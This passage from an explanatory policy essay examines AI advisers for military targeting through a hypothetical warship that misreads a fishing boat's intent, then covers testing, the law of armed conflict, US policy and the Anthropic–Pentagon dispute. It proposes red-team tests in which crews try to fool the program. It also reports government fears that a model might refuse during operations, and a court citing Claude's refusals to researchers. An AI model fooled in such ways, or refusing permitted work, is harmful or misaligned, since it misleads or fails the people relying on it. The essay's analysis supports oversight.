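P(attack) = (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.90

Suppose another 2% of boats want something from the ship, such as medical help or fuel, and approach it as directly as attackers do. Including them lowers the probability of an attack to 32%. The captain would still have to take that seriously, but would have more reason to radio the boat before firing.

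Several people had a chance to catch the error.

| Person | What they could have noticed | How haste weakens the check |
|---|---|---|
| Model builder | Two goals can't describe every boat near a port | Adding a third goal would delay delivery |
| Tester | The test boats only ever attacked or passed by | The tester reuses the builder's scenarios |
| Analyst | Local boats often ask ships for help | The analyst reads the 90% but not the assumptions |
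| Commander | A radio call or a flare would reveal more | The boat arrives in two minutes |
| Legal adviser | The ship's rules don't explain how much the program's estimate should count | Nobody has time to ask |

Suppose each of these five people, if not hurried, would independently catch the error half the time. About 3% of such errors would then get past everyone. If time pressure cuts the last three people's chances to 10% each, about 18% get through. If a rushed delivery also cuts the tester's chance to 10%, about 33% do. Real checks are probably less independent, because the analyst, commander and legal adviser may all be looking at the same 90% figure on the same display.

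Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over targeting decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Approval is a useful check only if the person giving it has time to find a reason to refuse. A legal adviser who reviews 20 recommendations in a 12-hour shift has 36 minutes for each. With 200 recommendations, that falls to less than four minutes.

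### Scope, data and human use

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, offer commanders a simple framework for judging decision-support systems. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, developed it in a 2025 report. It has three parts:

- Scope: is it clear what people should and shouldn't use the system for?
- Data: do the training data support the system's conclusions?
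- Human use: how does the operator understand the output, and how well do the person and the machine perform together?

Under scope, the framework distinguishes between predicting physical events and predicting people. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because engineers understand the physics and can test the model. Weather forecasters also understand the physics and have enormous amounts of data, but their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. People's choices don't follow known physical laws, and an observer can infer their thoughts only from what they do and say. Probasco and colleagues therefore want extra scrutiny of any system that predicts human behaviour. They cite a review which found that researchers had adequately validated few tactical or operational models that weren't based on physics.

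The program on the warship makes both kinds of prediction. If its estimate of the boat's speed is off by 5%, the predicted arrival time will be off by about seven seconds. No similar calculation bounds the error in the 90% figure, because that error depends on whether the builders thought of the right goals. A display that shows both numbers in the same typeface makes them look equally reliable.

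Better data would reduce some of this uncertainty but not all of it. Probasco and colleagues compare the remaining uncertainty to a coin toss. Past tosses can establish that the coin is fair, but even a long record of them can't be used to predict how the next one will land. The crew of an approaching boat, for example, may not have decided yet what to do when they reach the ship.

Data on enemy intentions are usually scarce too. For example, there have been at most hundreds of uprisings to learn from, and opponents hide their most valuable capabilities. CSET's summary suggests that traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable in such cases, because analysts can use their richer understanding of the context.

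The wording of the output affects how people use it. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. For the boat, the second wording might be "90% of boats that approached like this in our exercises were attacking". A captain reading that might well wonder whether any boat in those exercises had needed a doctor. But an IRL program can use this wording only if somebody has counted such cases, and the warship's 90% figure came from assumptions.

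The framework also covers the organisation around the operator, where speed and smaller staffs can become goals in themselves. Probasco and colleagues cite a press report that Israeli forces closely supervised their AI targeting aids before October 2023, then stopped reviewing each result individually. If that report is right, a policy change removed the check while the software stayed much the same.

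All five of their recommendations concern people. Commanders should set conditions for using a system and be able to withdraw it, operators should qualify on it, and units should regularly show that they can use it properly. Each unit should have an AI safety officer, and someone should record incidents and share them with developers and other users.

### Tests before use

The framework is general, but testers can turn it into specific tests for an IRL adviser. They should set the pass marks before seeing any results.

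Whoever checks the advice should start with cases where the suspected goal is absent, which the PNNL study of scientists lacked. For the warship, they would need records of boats that approached for harmless reasons, including some that headed straight for a ship. Even if the program raised no false alarms in 300 such cases, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 1%.

Testers also need opponents the program hasn't seen. If they divide all the records at random, boats from the same fleet will end up in both the training data and the test, and the score will be too high. They should leave out a whole fleet or navy, train on the others and test on the one they left out. Probasco and colleagues note that software trained to identify flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may not work in Germany, where the landscape looks very different.

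To test how well the program resists deception, the testers could tell a team of sailors how it works and ask them to reach the ship without raising the program's estimate of the chance of an attack. The testers should record how often the team succeeds and what it gives up to do so, because a disguise is less worrying if it makes an attack much less likely to work.

A program is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives 100 boats in an exercise an 80% probability of attacking, about 80 of them should be attackers. But a program that is calibrated in an exercise can be badly wrong in a real deployment, where attackers are much rarer. The same evidence then justifies a much lower probability, as it does in polygraph screening, so somebody has to reset the prior for each deployment.

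Finally, the program needs a way to abstain when the behaviour fits none of its goals or the evidence is too weak. Suppose it answers for 600 of 1,000 test tracks and gets 570 right, or 95%. If it also had to answer for the other 400 and got 220 right, its overall accuracy would fall to 79%. A program that always abstained would never be wrong, so testers should report how often it answers alongside its accuracy. They should also check that it abstains for boats like the one with the injured fisherman. The captain needs a plan for responding to an approaching boat when the program abstains.

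### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict applies to the people who use the advice. Its main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty but accepts its basic duties.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has also required commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither rule sets a probability threshold, so a program's 90% confidence that someone is a lawful target can't settle the question by itself.

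Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include doing everything feasible to verify the target, giving a warning when circumstances permit, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. In two minutes, the captain might be able to radio the boat, fire a flare and listen for a distress call. Little more may be feasible in that time, but a navy that expects such encounters can prepare for them months ahead.

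Lawyers judge a commander's decision by the information reasonably available at the time. This protects the captain from hindsight, but the standard also includes information the captain could easily have found. If a test report in the ship's files warned that the program had never encountered boats seeking help, the captain would find it hard to argue that nobody could have known.

A captain may also fire in self-defence. US rules of engagement allow a response to "hostile intent", which they define as the threat of imminent force. This is narrower than what IRL infers, because a crew might want to harm the ship without being about to do so. A program that reported that desire as hostile intent would be wrong under the US definition.

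If the captain fires and kills the fishermen, the captain can't pass the responsibility to the program. But an honest and reasonable mistake about a target generally isn't a war crime, so perhaps nobody would be criminally guilty. The state might still have to pay compensation, or choose to. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the Vincennes shot down an airliner, without admitting legal liability.

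### Can software tell what an act is for?

Whether civilians are taking part in the fighting often depends on why they are doing something. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch, and a camera would record much the same movements. A local soldier might know that farmers there irrigate at night, but a program can use that fact only if somebody has included it in the model or the data. If soldiers recorded every digger they attacked as a bomber and nobody checked, a program trained on those records would also learn to repeat their mistakes.

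One reply is that people misread purposes too, especially when they are tired or frightened, as the Vincennes crew showed. Software can compare a site with thousands of older pictures and point out something an exhausted analyst missed. It may not need to infer a purpose to do this. For example, a program with access to recent images of the school in Minab could have flagged the children's play markings.

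This reply is most convincing when staff use software only to find reasons not to attack. Even then, they may check less carefully because they expect the software to catch mistakes. Suppose staff working alone fail to recognise 10% of civilian sites, and the software catches half of those they miss. If they stay equally careful, the failure rate falls to 5%. If they relax and miss 25%, it rises to 12.5%, which is worse than without the software. Careful use could reduce harm to civilians, but an armed force would have to test staff and software together to know whether it did.

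### US policy in late 2026

The main US policy on human judgment is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. According to a summary by the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force and must have performed well under realistic conditions. But the directive covers weapon systems, and a program that only advises a captain doesn't clearly count as one. "Appropriate" is also vague enough that a hurried approval might qualify.

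The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update within 90 days, partly to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or restricted human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but there is no public sign of a revised directive.

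The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI more broadly. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They promised to give systems well-defined uses, test them throughout their service lives, train people to avoid automation bias and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These promises would suit the warship's program well, but they aren't legally binding, and the Declaration has no inspectors to check that governments keep them.

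The Pentagon has also shifted its priorities towards speed. Under a January 2026 strategy, the department must become "AI first" and use models free from suppliers' limits on lawful military uses, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. One Pentagon office is in charge of both spreading AI and overseeing its responsible use. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February.

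That month, the office's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. A council for discussing problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. At a hearing in May 2025, Republican Representative Don Bacon complained of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

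The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of them at an early stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. But four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent all 378 uses, but an unmonitored system could keep repeating the warship's mistake for a long time.

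### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits on use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background to one such case. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

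Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The government argued that control over military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, not to a technology company. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche repeated this position in a post quoted by MeriTalk. The government also feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Judging by these statements, much of the dispute was about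 who could rule out such uses.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

The California court ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

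On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law. That law didn't require malicious intent by the supplier, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), though the dissenting judge thought it did. The majority found the Pentagon's fears reasonable because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would break its terms. The majority also disagreed with the California court about the motive, finding that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

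Both rulings are in force. The California injunction blocks the broader designation, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling could discourage AI developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed it on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case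 Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the error on the warship. A captain made the final decision, so it wasn't autonomous warfare, and nobody was spying on Americans. Anthropic also couldn't have detected a violation, because its limits were purely contractual and it had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude.

### Who can check what

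| Check | What it can catch | Why it might miss the error on the warship |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier limits | Whole categories of use | A person made the decision, and the supplier couldn't see it |
| Military testing | False alarms, poor calibration and missing goals | Nobody thought to include boats seeking help |
| Courts | Unlawful government decisions and some crimes | They act afterwards and rarely review individual strikes |
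| Legislatures | Missing rules, staff and test results | They can't review each recommendation |

Military testing is the most direct check, since it can find a missing goal before anyone relies on the program. But the military usually chooses its own tests and may be in a hurry to deploy. Testers need information from both the supplier, which knows more about how its model fails, and the military, which knows more about where it will use the model. A contract could require the supplier to disclose known weaknesses without giving it a say over operations.

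Courts are better placed to review a contract than an attack. In 1998, the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, saying it was linked to chemical weapons. The owners denied this and sued. In 2010, the same Washington appeals court that later heard Anthropic's case refused to decide whether the attack had been a mistake, because it considered this a political question. A court might turn away the fishermen's families for the same reason.

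Congress can act earlier. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it might apply to some advisory systems that the Pentagon's directive doesn't cover. Congress was still negotiating the final bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats take control of the defence committees on 3 January 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes, and may want different rules.

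A general requirement for human judgement wouldn't help the captain much, since the captain already had the final say. Congress could instead require the Pentagon to test advisory programs on harmless cases, give the results to the programs' users, and report serious errors to Congress. Before another ship received the program used on the warship, lawmakers could then ask why it had only two goals.
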